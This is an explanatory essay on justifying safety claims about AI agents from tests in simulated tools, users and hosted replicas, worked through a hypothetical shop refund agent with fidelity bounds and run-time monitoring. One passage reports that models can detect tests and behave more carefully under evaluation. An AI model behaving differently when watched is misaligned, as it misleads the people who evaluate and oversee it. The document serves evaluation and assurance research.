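# Justifying safety claims about deployed AI agents from tests in simulated environments

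## What stand-in environments are and what a passed test leaves to be shown

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as write. The model receives a request and descriptions of the tools it may use. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the response to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the session ends. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot might, an agent that goes wrong may send an email, delete a record or pay out money before anybody reads what it wrote.

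Developers therefore often test agents in places where they can do no harm. A language model or mock code answers the tool calls, a copy of a website on the testers' machines replaces the real site, or a second language model plays the customer. A *stand-in environment* is any such substitute for an agent's real surroundings. Tests there show how the agent behaves in the stand-in, but the people who must approve it want to know what it will do with real customers and real money. Inferring that from the test results takes a further argument.

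### Why testers keep agents away from live systems

The obvious reason to test agents in a stand-in environment is to avoid side effects on real systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers emulate outside services before they grant an agent real access, so that they can watch it delete records or transfer money without consequences. For agents that browse the web, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) lists spamming, policy violations and accidental changes to data among the risks of practising on real services. The problem is most acute for unreleased models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such a model, if given access to live systems, could leak sensitive information or do damage during the evaluation meant to forecast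 those harms.

Testers also use stand-in environments for practical reasons. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that real services require access keys, impose quotas and change their interfaces without much warning. Live websites also change, but a tester comparing two versions of an agent needs to run both on the same pages. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the original tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from real sites, went out of date within two years.

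### Four kinds of stand-in

A *simulated tool* returns a response produced by a language model or mock code instead of the real service. The simulator of Castellani and colleagues first uses ordinary code to check that the call names the tool correctly and supplies the required arguments in the right types. A language model then checks whether the arguments are consistent with each other and with the recorded state of the task. If they are, the model writes a response, using the recorded state where it is relevant and making up plausible data for the rest. A flight-booking tool, for example, should therefore refuse to book a seat on a full flight. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) instead uses code tools that update and read a state held in memory, without contacting a real service. Code gives the same answer every time, while a language model is less predictable but can imitate more complicated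 tools.

Some simulated tools are much cruder. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), every tool call returns a well-formed response, as if it had succeeded. That suits testing whether agents are willing to act on harmful instructions, but not testing how they handle error messages.

A *hosted replica* is a working copy of a website or application that the testers run on their own machines. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides 20 of them, including a team chat that imitates Slack and a support-ticket system that imitates Zendesk. Each application returns to the same starting data before every task, so the changes an agent makes in one task cannot affect the next. In one task, the agent must use a separate note-taking application to summarise a support ticket about dropped VPN connections and name the person assigned to it. The replicas reproduce the workflow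 of the originals, but their data and features may differ. Yuan and colleagues observe that most controlled environments also lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of the real web, and argue that they therefore overstate how robust agents are.

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person the agent serves. The widely used customer-service benchmark tau-bench has one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people, describes the benchmark. The simulated user receives instructions with particular goals, and the agent must find out what the customer wants, consult a database and follow a written policy. The 115 retail tasks include changing pending orders and returning delivered ones. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain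 the required information. A later version, which Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) describes, has 375 tasks and adds telecoms and banking.

Companies test their own products in the same way. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests new versions of the agent that handles card requests from its customers in Brazil. Synthetic customers respond to the agent's messages, and the simulator intercepts its tool calls and returns invented results, so calls that would change something never reach the bank's systems. Petri, an open-source toolbox from Anthropic, also combines simulated users with simulated tools. One model acts out the scenario and another scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

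*Replayed production records* start from real use. In *deployment simulation*, OpenAI's version, Williams and colleagues cut off a conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and let the unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The user's words are real, but only one reply is new and the user never answers it. Tools are harder to replay because the files and services behind the original conversation have changed since. The researchers therefore had another language model answer the tool calls for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using the original conversation and a copy of the code from that date.

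### A shop's customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to run its customer service. The agent reads orders, issues refunds and answers customers, making about 20 tool calls per session. The shop's policy covers matters such as who may have a refund and which details the agent may disclose. Before launch, the shop wants to be able to claim that the agent will breach this policy in under 5% of sessions. This claim sets an upper limit of 5% on the *failure rate*, the share of sessions in which the agent does something the safety claim rules out.

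The shop's testers build a stand-in environment with simulated tools and users and run 20,000 sessions in it. The agent breaches policy in 400 of them (2.0%).

### The five premises

A measured rate of 2.0% seems to leave plenty of room under a ceiling of 5%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take over a definition from robotics that makes the room explicit: the gap is the value of a metric in simulation minus the value of the same metric in reality. The shop's claim is true as long as the real failure rate is less than 3 percentage points above the simulated one. Nothing in the 20,000 sessions measures that difference. To get from the result to the claim, the shop has to assume five things:

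1. The agent rarely failed in the stand-in.
2. The stand-in matches deployment where it matters.
3. The tests cover what will arise.
4. The agent behaves the same when somebody is testing it.
5. Deployment stays as described.

If any of these is false, the test is no longer a reason to believe the conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true.

The 2.0% failure rate includes only breaches that the scoring procedure found. If the procedure catches only two breaches in five, the true rate in the stand-in is 5%. For instance, a tau-bench-style check of the final database would miss a breach in which the agent read out another customer's address, because disclosing it doesn't change the database. Chance is a much smaller concern, since with 20,000 independent sessions it would rarely move the figure by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

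No stand-in matches deployment exactly, but only some differences could change whether the agent acts safely. These differences make up the *fidelity gap*. The colour of a button on the refund page probably makes no difference, but a time-out might. Suppose the real payment service times out in one session in twenty, after it has paid the refund, while the simulated tool always confirms at once. An agent that treats each time-out as a failure and pays again will breach policy in 5% of sessions for this reason alone, but this breach will never occur in testing. Liu and colleagues list time-outs and partial failures among the typical differences between training environments and real ones, and Alcobaça and colleagues state that their own simulation does not test backend behaviour, delays, persistent state or side effects. OpenAI's replays underestimated the rate of one GPT-5.4 misbehaviour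 by a factor of 21, an error that Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to mismatches between the replay environment and production.

*Coverage* is the share of situations arising in deployment that the tests represent. Even if a stand-in imitates every tool perfectly, its tests can omit situations that arise in deployment. Suppose 10% of the shop's real sessions concern gifts that the recipient wants to return, but no test session does. If the agent breaches policy in 40% of those sessions and 2.0% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. Large differences between groups of users are quite possible. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's tool-call error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones, largely because the model copied words from the user's language into fields that required English.

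The shop also has to assume that its agent is no more careful in tests than at work. Models can often infer from artificial details that a session is a test, and when they do, Anthropic writes, the researcher can no longer see how the model behaves in general. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. If the simulated customers all write in the same polished style, and the shop's agent follows policy more strictly when it notices this, the 2.0% describes only how the agent behaves in tests.

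The test result depends on a description of the deployment as the shop envisaged it on the day of the test, and that description goes out of date. The shop may later extend its refund period, give the agent a tool for issuing vouchers, or replace the underlying model. Customers' behaviour changes too, as when returns surge after Christmas. Williams and colleagues name new tools, world events and seasonal patterns as reasons why past traffic may not resemble future traffic, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new powers to act.

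Small departures from the assumptions can add up even when none of the assumptions is outright false. If imperfect fidelity, missing situations and more careful behaviour in tests each raise the real failure rate by 40%, an increase that would be hard to notice in any one of them, the shop's failure rate is 2.0% × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 5.5%. Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel, as Williams and colleagues found in their forecasts, but the shop cannot count on that without measuring them.

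### Why a failure proves more than a pass

In one of the 400 bad sessions, the agent might refund an order that the shop had already refunded. The shop can conclude that this can happen in deployment if a real customer could have sent the same messages and the real tools could have returned the same responses. It does not matter whether the other 19,999 sessions were representative, or whether the shop will add a tool next year. Some doubt remains, since the agent might have recognised the test and behaved worse because nothing was at stake. The failure also does not establish how often the same thing will happen, but the shop can start on a repair without knowing that.

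This holds only if the stand-in behaved like the real system in that session, and early simulators often did not. ToolEmu, one of the first, used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. A stand-in may also record an attempt that a real system would have stopped, such as a second refund on the same order, which the shop's payment provider might reject. Even so, a reported failure is comparatively easy to check, because a person can read the transcript and compare each simulated response with what the real tool returns.

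No transcript can show that the agent will keep to policy in real sessions. The 19,600 clean sessions show that it kept to policy 19,600 times in the stand-in. To conclude that it will breach policy in under 5% of real sessions, the shop needs all five premises. The evidence is even weaker for rare and serious failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of missing it is about 90%. Missing such a failure need not invalidate a 5% ceiling on ordinary breaches, but it would invalidate a claim that the agent will never empty the shop's account.

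Nubank's procedure fits this asymmetry well. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to screen out bad candidates, and the screen caught faulty tool calls and a wrongly configured model server before they reached any customer. A candidate that passes becomes eligible for a live trial, in which some customers get the new version and others the old. They argue that the simulator can be imperfect because they are comparing two versions that both run in it, so they don't need to reproduce production figures exactly. That seems reasonable as long as the simulator distorts both versions' results to a similar degree. The shop's claim is more demanding, since it sets an absolute ceiling on the failure rate and the shop has no earlier agent to compare with.

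## Stating the claim together with its assumptions about the environment

Suppose the payment service starts timing out a month after launch, and the agent pays some customers twice. The people who approved the launch will want to know whether the shop's claim was wrong or never covered this case. They cannot tell from a claim like "the agent is safe" or "the agent will breach policy in under 5% of sessions", because neither includes an assumption about the payment service.

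The shop can avoid the dispute by including its assumptions about the environment in the claim. A *conditional guarantee* is a safety claim that holds only if the deployment environment fits an *environment model*, an explicit description of how the environment can behave. If the model describes a payment service that always answers, the guarantee doesn't cover time-outs, and anyone who reads the claim can notice this before launch.

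### What the claim has to name

A usable conditional guarantee names the system, the failure, a bound on how often the failure occurs, the period, and the assumptions about the environment. The shop could write:

> Version 1 of the customer-service agent will breach the shop's written policy in fewer than 5% of customer sessions during the three months after launch, if the listed assumptions about its environment hold.

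"Version 1" must mean one specific combination of language model, instructions and tools, because changing any of them produces an untested agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties the test evidence to a single version. It also defines an "operational envelope" for the agent: the actions it may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply and how far it may act without human approval. In the paper's example, a compliance agent may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them, but may not approve loans. The shop's agent may read orders, issue refunds and answer customers.

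The bound applies to all sessions together, so the shop needs a separate bound for any group it especially cares about, such as customers returning gifts, or any kind of breach it especially cares about, such as disclosing an address. The period matters because the assumptions become less reliable over time.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Conditional claims backed by test results were the most common form. The paper distinguishes a "constrained" claim, under which the system is safe within stated limits, from an "envelope-constrained" one, under which the system must also detect that it has left those limits and then stop, do less or hand over to a person. The second kind is more useful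 to the shop's customers, because learning afterwards that an assumption had failed does not help them.

The shop can always make its claim easier to defend by assuming more. If it assumed that no customer ever lies, the claim would no longer cover many of the hardest sessions, but it would hardly ever apply. A reviewer should therefore ask how often each assumption is likely to be false.

### Drawing up the list from four gaps

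Liu and colleagues trace the difference between simulated and real results to four sources, which make a good checklist: what the agent observes about the current state, the actions it takes, the probabilities with which the state then changes, and the reward that records how good the outcome was. These sources come from describing the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions.

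An *observation gap* is a difference between what the agent reads in simulation and what it reads in deployment. Simulators tend to supply complete and clean information, while real information may be noisy, late or incomplete. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues mention typing errors, irrelevant text and badly transcribed speech. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran a money-laundering screening agent in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process. They report that the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names.

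An *action gap* means that the agent has different tools in deployment than in the test, or that the same tool call has a different effect. The tools in a test are usually easy to tell apart, but real tools may overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoy tools that share the correct tool's name but have empty or wrong parameter descriptions.

A *transition gap* is a difference between the simulated and real environments in how they respond to the agent's actions. The payment service's time-outs are one example. Customers' reactions are another, because simulated customers may accept a refusal that real customers might argue about for an hour.

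The *reward gap* needs some adaptation for the shop. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with delay and cost, which accuracy tests don't measure. The shop's score is a count of policy breaches, so its reward gap is the difference between the breaches its scoring procedure counts and those that occur.

Applied to the shop, the four headings produce a list like this:

| Gap | The shop assumes that | Example of a violation |
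|---|---|---|
| Observation | customers write in the languages that the tests used | a customer writes in Polish |
| Observation | the order records are complete and up to date | a refund that staff issued by telephone is missing |
| Action | the agent has the same tools, with the same descriptions, as in the tests | the shop adds a voucher tool that resembles the refund tool |
| Action | each refund call pays the stated amount once | the service pays in the wrong currency |
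| Transition | the payment service confirms or rejects every refund within 30 seconds | the service pays and then times out |
| Transition | customers react to refusals as the simulated users did | a customer pleads through twenty messages |
| Reward | the scoring procedure finds every breach | the agent discloses an address and the scorer checks only the database |
| Reward | the policy in force is the one that the scorer applied | the shop shortens its refund period |

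The headings describe only what happens within a session, so they omit coverage. The shop therefore has to add the assumption that customers bring the same mix of requests as in the test sessions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a textbook, states the corresponding condition explicitly when it compares one policy in two environments, requiring both to have the same distribution of starting states.

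### Proofs that hold relative to a model

Researchers who verify robots and other autonomous systems have long had to write down their assumptions about the environment. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, and a proof about a robot's effect on the world needs a mathematical description of that world.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses a robot that searches a grid for a human to show how assumptions about the environment enter a proof. The verifier first uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of the system, to prove that the robot either comes to believe that it sees the human or visits every square. This result covers only the robot's beliefs and movements, so a robot with a faulty camera could satisfy it without finding anybody. To prove that the robot will find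 the human, the verifier also assumes that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motor control works. In general, if the system has property φ, the environment has property ψ, and φ and ψ together imply ξ, then the system achieves ξ in that environment.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a model checker that examines the actual code the agent will run. It can prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, but whether the agent is really there depends on its sensors.

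The shop cannot use this method on its agent as a whole. Tuan and Sanyal point out that model checking assumes exact rules for how a system moves from one state to the next (well-defined transition functions), which language-model agents lack. Neural networks that interpret camera images pose a similar difficulty. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, addresses it with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the verifier proves that the rest of the system is safe as long as the hard-to-model component meets a stated assumption.

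The shop could do something similar for double refunds by putting a short piece of ordinary code in front of the refund tool to reject any refund for an order that already has one on record. The shop can then prove that no order receives two refunds, whatever the language model writes or the customer says. The proof assumes that every refund passes through the check and that the record contains every refund paid. This approach works because a program can recognise a second refund. Writing code that recognises every improper disclosure in free text would be much harder.

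The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends this form of argument to AI systems in general. It calls for three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases. The world model need not describe everything, but it must cover all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards including too many possibilities.

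In the shop's case, the policy is the specification and the list of assumptions is a rough world model. The 20,000 test sessions are a weak substitute for the verifier because they cover only a sample of what can happen in the stand-in.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3 it is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited, and at level 4 it is formally verified against the laws of physics. A language model that plays the shop's payment service is at level 1. A simulated service that engineers wrote as code and checked against the provider's documentation would be closer to level 3. A single safety argument can mix levels, with stronger models for engineered parts and weaker ones for people.

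### The objection that nobody can model customers and open software

Someone could object that no usable model of the environment exists, because the payment provider can change its software without telling the shop and customers can type anything they like. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to a more general version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough even in principle.

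They first answer that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. They add that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate enough models of the world must be possible too. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit.

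The reply about powerful planners doesn't help the shop, because its agent can pay the wrong person even if nobody can predict what customers will do. The last reply seems right, and it is the main reason for listing the assumptions, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that if sufficiently accurate models are impossible, then it is presumably impossible to ensure that a system is safe at all. That is plausible for proofs but less so for a 5% ceiling on the failure rate. A trial on a random sample of real sessions would let the shop estimate that rate without describing its customers, as long as later sessions resembled the sampled ones.

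Even that condition can fail, because people may change how they behave around the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles in the same conditions, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Similarly, customers who discover that an agent gives in after the fifth request may start to keep asking.

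To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and verifying the system against every behaviour in the set. This suits the double-refund check, which works whatever the customer writes, but not the agent's conversation. For the conversation, the shop would have to show that no message, however manipulative, could lead to a breach, which no number of test sessions can do.

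*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their environment, instead of people writing them by hand, in a form that supports formal analysis. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by a model's simplifications. This is still a research agenda. For now, the shop can list specific assumptions about its customers but can't write a complete model of them. The list is enough for a conditional guarantee, though a reader has to judge whether it omits anything important.

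### How far apart the two failure rates can be

Simulated tools will never behave exactly like real ones, so the shop wants to know how much inaccuracy its claim can tolerate. According to the *simulation lemma*, a result from reinforcement learning, any given way of acting earns nearly the same return in a model as in the real environment if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones. Kearns and Singh proved this in 2002 for a program that learns a model of an unknown environment and plans with it.

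Their version requires greater accuracy as the number of possible states grows, which makes it useless for conversations, where every different text is a different state. Later versions compare whole probability distributions, so the number of states no longer matters. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the tightest possible bound of this kind. For failure rates, the argument goes as follows:

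1. Imagine the same agent handling the same customer twice, once in the stand-in and once in deployment. Let the agent make the same random choices both times, and hold the customer's behaviour fixed in the same sense. The two sessions are identical up to the first tool response.
2. Suppose that, after any identical history, the simulated response can be matched to the real one except with probability e. Formally, take each possible response, note the smaller of its two probabilities (simulated and real), and add these up. The total, called the overlap, must be at least 1 − e.
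3. If the first responses match, the agent reads the same text in both sessions and makes the same next call. The argument then repeats. All H responses match with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
4. If all the responses match, the agent breaches policy in both sessions or in neither. The two failure rates can therefore differ by at most the probability of a mismatch somewhere, which is no more than 1 − (1 − e)^H.

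The difference depends heavily on the number of calls:

| Mismatch probability e | Largest difference, 20 calls | Largest difference, 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 points | 87 points |
| 0.001 | 2.0 points | 18 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

With e = 0.001, the shop's 2.0% rate in testing could rise to at most about 4.0% in deployment, which is under the ceiling. Leaving chance aside, the shop has 3 points of room below the ceiling, so it can tolerate a mismatch in about one response in 660. An agent that made 200 calls per session would need a simulator about ten times as accurate. The shop could also cap the number of calls per session instead of assuming that sessions stay short.

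Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound closely related to this one in a footnote. If a policy has been proved safe relative to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

The bound describes the worst case, and Lobel and Parr construct two environments to show that this case can occur. In one, the agent stays in a good state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at every step of permanently entering a bad state. The shop's equivalent would be an agent that never fails in the stand-in and commits a breach every time a real response differs from the simulated one. Most real mismatches are less harmful. For example, a delivery date in an unexpected format will seldom make the agent disclose an address.

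A better proof will not remove the bound's dependence on session length, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result. The paper instead tries to improve how developers train the simulator. The shop can also tighten the bound by using what it knows about particular tools. Suppose each session includes one refund call, the payment service times out on 5% of those calls, and every other simulated tool is perfect. Setting e = 0.05 for all 20 calls gives a useless bound of 64 points. If the shop uses 0.05 for the refund call and zero for the rest, the bound is 5 points. That is still too large to support its claim, but the calculation shows which tool needs attention.

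### Why e is hard to bound from above

Finding e is much harder than doing the arithmetic with it. The shop first has to decide what counts as a match. A simulated response with an invented order number is never identical to the real one, so the shop will probably count two responses as matching if they agree in everything relevant. Step 3 then needs another assumption, that the agent acts the same way on texts that differ only in irrelevant details. This assumption could fail if the agent recognised the invented number as a sign of a test. The problem is worse for customers' messages, because two people hardly ever write the same sentence. Under a strict definition of a match, e would be close to 1 for every message and the bound would be worthless, so the derivation holds the customer fixed.

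The shop needs fewer comparisons when sessions are short. If it compares 3,000 independent pairs of responses and finds no mismatch, it can be 95% confident that the average mismatch rate for calls of that kind is below 0.001. For sessions of 200 calls, it would need about 20,000 pairs to reach the accuracy its claim requires.

But the bound requires e to hold after every history the agent can reach, and an average over ordinary calls may hide a situation in which the simulator is usually wrong. Kearns and Singh deal with this by treating a state as known only when their program has tried every action there many times. That is hard for the shop, whose agent hardly ever has the same conversation twice. An average would be enough if the shop took it over the calls this agent makes in real sessions, since the difference in failure rates is at most H times that average, but there are no such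 calls before launch.

The most important calls are also the hardest to compare between the real and simulated systems. The shop can look up an order in both without consequences, but it cannot issue thousands of real refunds to compare the responses. If it uses the payment provider's test mode, it is only comparing its simulation with another simulation. Rare responses are also hard to compare, because one successful call doesn't show whether the same call would time out once in a thousand attempts.

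Tests that try to tell simulated responses from real ones can only show that e is at least a certain size, because a better test might find differences that the first one missed. The shop also cannot rely on a simulator's general accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to rely on, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. In practice, the bound is more useful for working out how accurate the shop's simulator must be than for certifying that it is accurate enough.

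### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Since the shop cannot establish every assumption before launch, it should watch for violations afterwards. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, proposed a way to do this for formally verified agents. Any model of the real world is incomplete, so a proof that relies on one may not apply. They therefore use the environment model twice, first in the proof and then to detect violations after launch.

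The engineer first uses a notation called trace expressions to describe which sequences of events the environment can produce. From this description, software generates the simulated environment in which a model checker examines the agent. If the proof succeeds, the engineer runs the same description alongside the real system as a *run-time monitor*, a program that compares each event with what the model allows. If an event falls outside the model, the proof no longer applies. Because the proof and the monitor share one description, the engineer can't accidentally monitor a different assumption from the one in the proof. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published the worked examples, two cruise-control agents with constraints on their surroundings.

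The shop has no such proof, but it can use the same idea. Its environment model could require exactly one confirmation or rejection within 30 seconds of each refund call. If neither arrives, the monitor blocks further refunds on that order and passes the session to staff. If this happens during testing, the shop should add time-outs to the stand-in and rerun the tests.

Recent tools for language-model agents mostly monitor the agent rather than its environment. Liu and colleagues describe ShieldAgent, a second agent that intercepts unsafe or invalid tool calls before they take effect, and suggest adapting it to cases where the simulated tools don't reflect all the constraints of the real ones. Tuan and Sanyal mention a Microsoft toolkit that enforces rules on agents at run time. Such a guard can stop many breaches, but it depends on its own assumptions. Suppose the shop's guard blocks a refund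 if the records already contain one for the same order. If a refund times out after the money is sent but before it is recorded, the guard will let a second one through. The shop could fix this by recording each refund before sending it.

Some of the shop's assumptions are easy to monitor. Ordinary code can check how long the payment service takes, whether its responses have the expected form, which tools and model version are in use, and whether the policy has changed. Software can also recognise a message in a language the tests didn't include. A change in the mix of requests takes longer to detect, because the shop has to compare proportions over days or weeks.

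Deciding what to monitor is difficult. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) considers systems that agents can join or leave at any time, where verification in advance is clearly insufficient, and quotes the view that specifying the requirements to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using run-time verification. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, observe that traditional methods often separate assurance during development from assurance during operation, so the safety argument cannot adapt when the system changes. In the review by Lee and colleagues, at most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

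A monitor that sees only messages and tool responses cannot check some other assumptions. It can confirm that an order record has the right format, but not that the record is true or that a parcel the customer reports missing really failed to arrive. If the scoring procedure misses a kind of breach in testing, it will also miss it in live sessions. The shop needs people to read a sample of sessions and check them against payment and delivery records, which they can do only after the sessions have taken place. The shop also cannot monitor assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

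The assumption that the agent behaves the same in tests as in deployment concerns the agent, not its environment. A live session shows what the agent did for a real customer, but not what it would have done if it had believed the same conversation was a test.

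## Checking simulated tools against real ones

The shop cannot prove that its simulated tools match the real ones closely enough to support its claim, but it can look for mismatches. Several research groups published ways to do this in 2026.

### How a language model answers a tool call

The idea of using a language model to emulate tools goes back to Ruan and colleagues' ToolEmu, which Williams and colleagues credit and extend. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents models trained specifically to simulate environments. Their prompts have up to five parts: a description of the job, the actions available to the agent, the starting state, example exchanges, and instructions for the particular simulation.

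In one example, the model simulates a Linux terminal. The starting state lists the operating system, the installed software and the free disk space, and the instructions require the installation of a large package to fail for lack of space. When the agent sends a command, the model writes the text it expects the terminal to display. Before answering the next command, the model rereads the history, which now includes the previous command and response.

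The shop's simulator would read descriptions of the order and refund tools, a few order records, and perhaps an instruction that the customer's parcel is lost. There is no order database or payment service behind the responses. A refund is recorded only as a line of text in the history, and the simulator's model has to take that line into account whenever the agent looks up the order again.

### Typical errors

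A simulator can lose track of earlier changes, which *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) calls state drift. The shop's simulator might confirm a refund and, ten calls later, describe the same order as paid and not refunded. If the agent then refunds it again, the test records a breach that might not have happened if the simulator had kept accurate records.

Simulators can also invent records. If a customer gives an order number that doesn't exist, the real tool reports no match, but a language model simulating the tool may make up a convincing order. The test then doesn't show how the agent treats a customer who never bought anything. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem for any tool that relies on a hidden database, such as an airline's reservation system.

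Simulated tools often return error messages that are too general. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulator working only from a tool's documentation returned generic error templates where the real server returned specific codes. The simulator also rejected valid calls because of constraints it had made up. For the shop, the difference between "already refunded" and "request failed" matters because the agent may retry the refund after seeing the second message.

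Simulated access checks can be too loose or too strict. A simulator with no list of accounts may return any customer's address on request, so the test records a disclosure that the real system would have blocked. Checks that are too strict are more dangerous because the test then includes a safeguard that is missing in deployment. For example, the simulator may block access to other customers' orders because its prompt limits customers to their own, even though the shop has given the agent an account that can open every order.

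Simulated services seldom fail unless someone sets them up to. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour, so a simulator without failures probably makes an agent look safer than it is.

### OpenAI's experiment with coding sessions

Coding agents are especially hard to test with simulated tools because one session can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files, repositories and network services. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 employee sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sampled uniformly from those for which they had the full state of the code. The agent in the original sessions was GPT-5.4. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 took the final turn of each conversation, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

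The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

1. **The original session.** If the new agent makes a call that the old one made, the simulator can return the same result. If the call is merely similar, it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce outages that occurred in the original.
2. **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in a copy of the code and return the actual output, provided that they need no network or other outside state.
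3. **A database of past calls and responses.** Searching other conversations shows the simulator what a tool's responses usually look like.
4. **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers used a *discriminator*, a model based on GPT-5.4 and used to tell real runs from simulated ones. It read the shared start of a conversation and two versions of the final turn in random order, then had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the discriminator picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested appeared to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

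The language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from giving it information about the real system. The shop could provide similar information through transcripts of its staff's sessions, a copy of the order database, a log of the payment service's past responses, and read-only access to current orders.

The result has limits. Williams and colleagues say that the first of these aids is less useful when the new agent takes a substantially different path from the old one. Those are often the sessions safety testers care about most. The sample also excludes every session without a full record of the code, where the simulator would have had to work without the second aid.

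The researchers had AI agents tune the prompts in alternation over eight rounds, first the simulator's to make its output more convincing, then the discriminator's to make it better at detecting simulation. This made the discriminator harder to fool than one with an untuned prompt, but it also tuned the simulator to fool that particular discriminator. Both used GPT-5.4 and may have missed the same things. A more independent test would use a discriminator from another developer, on sessions not used in the tuning.

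### What a discriminator test can prove

Suppose the shop shows a discriminator one response at a time, half of them real and half simulated. As in the simulation lemma, let e be the probability that a simulated response does not match the real one. The discriminator's accuracy, a, then gives a lower limit on e:

1. Where the real and simulated responses match, they are the same text. The discriminator has no way to tell them apart, so it is right half the time on average.
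2. Where they don't match, it can at best always be right.
3. Its accuracy is therefore at most (1 − e)/2 + e, which equals (1 + e)/2. It follows that e is at least 2a − 1.

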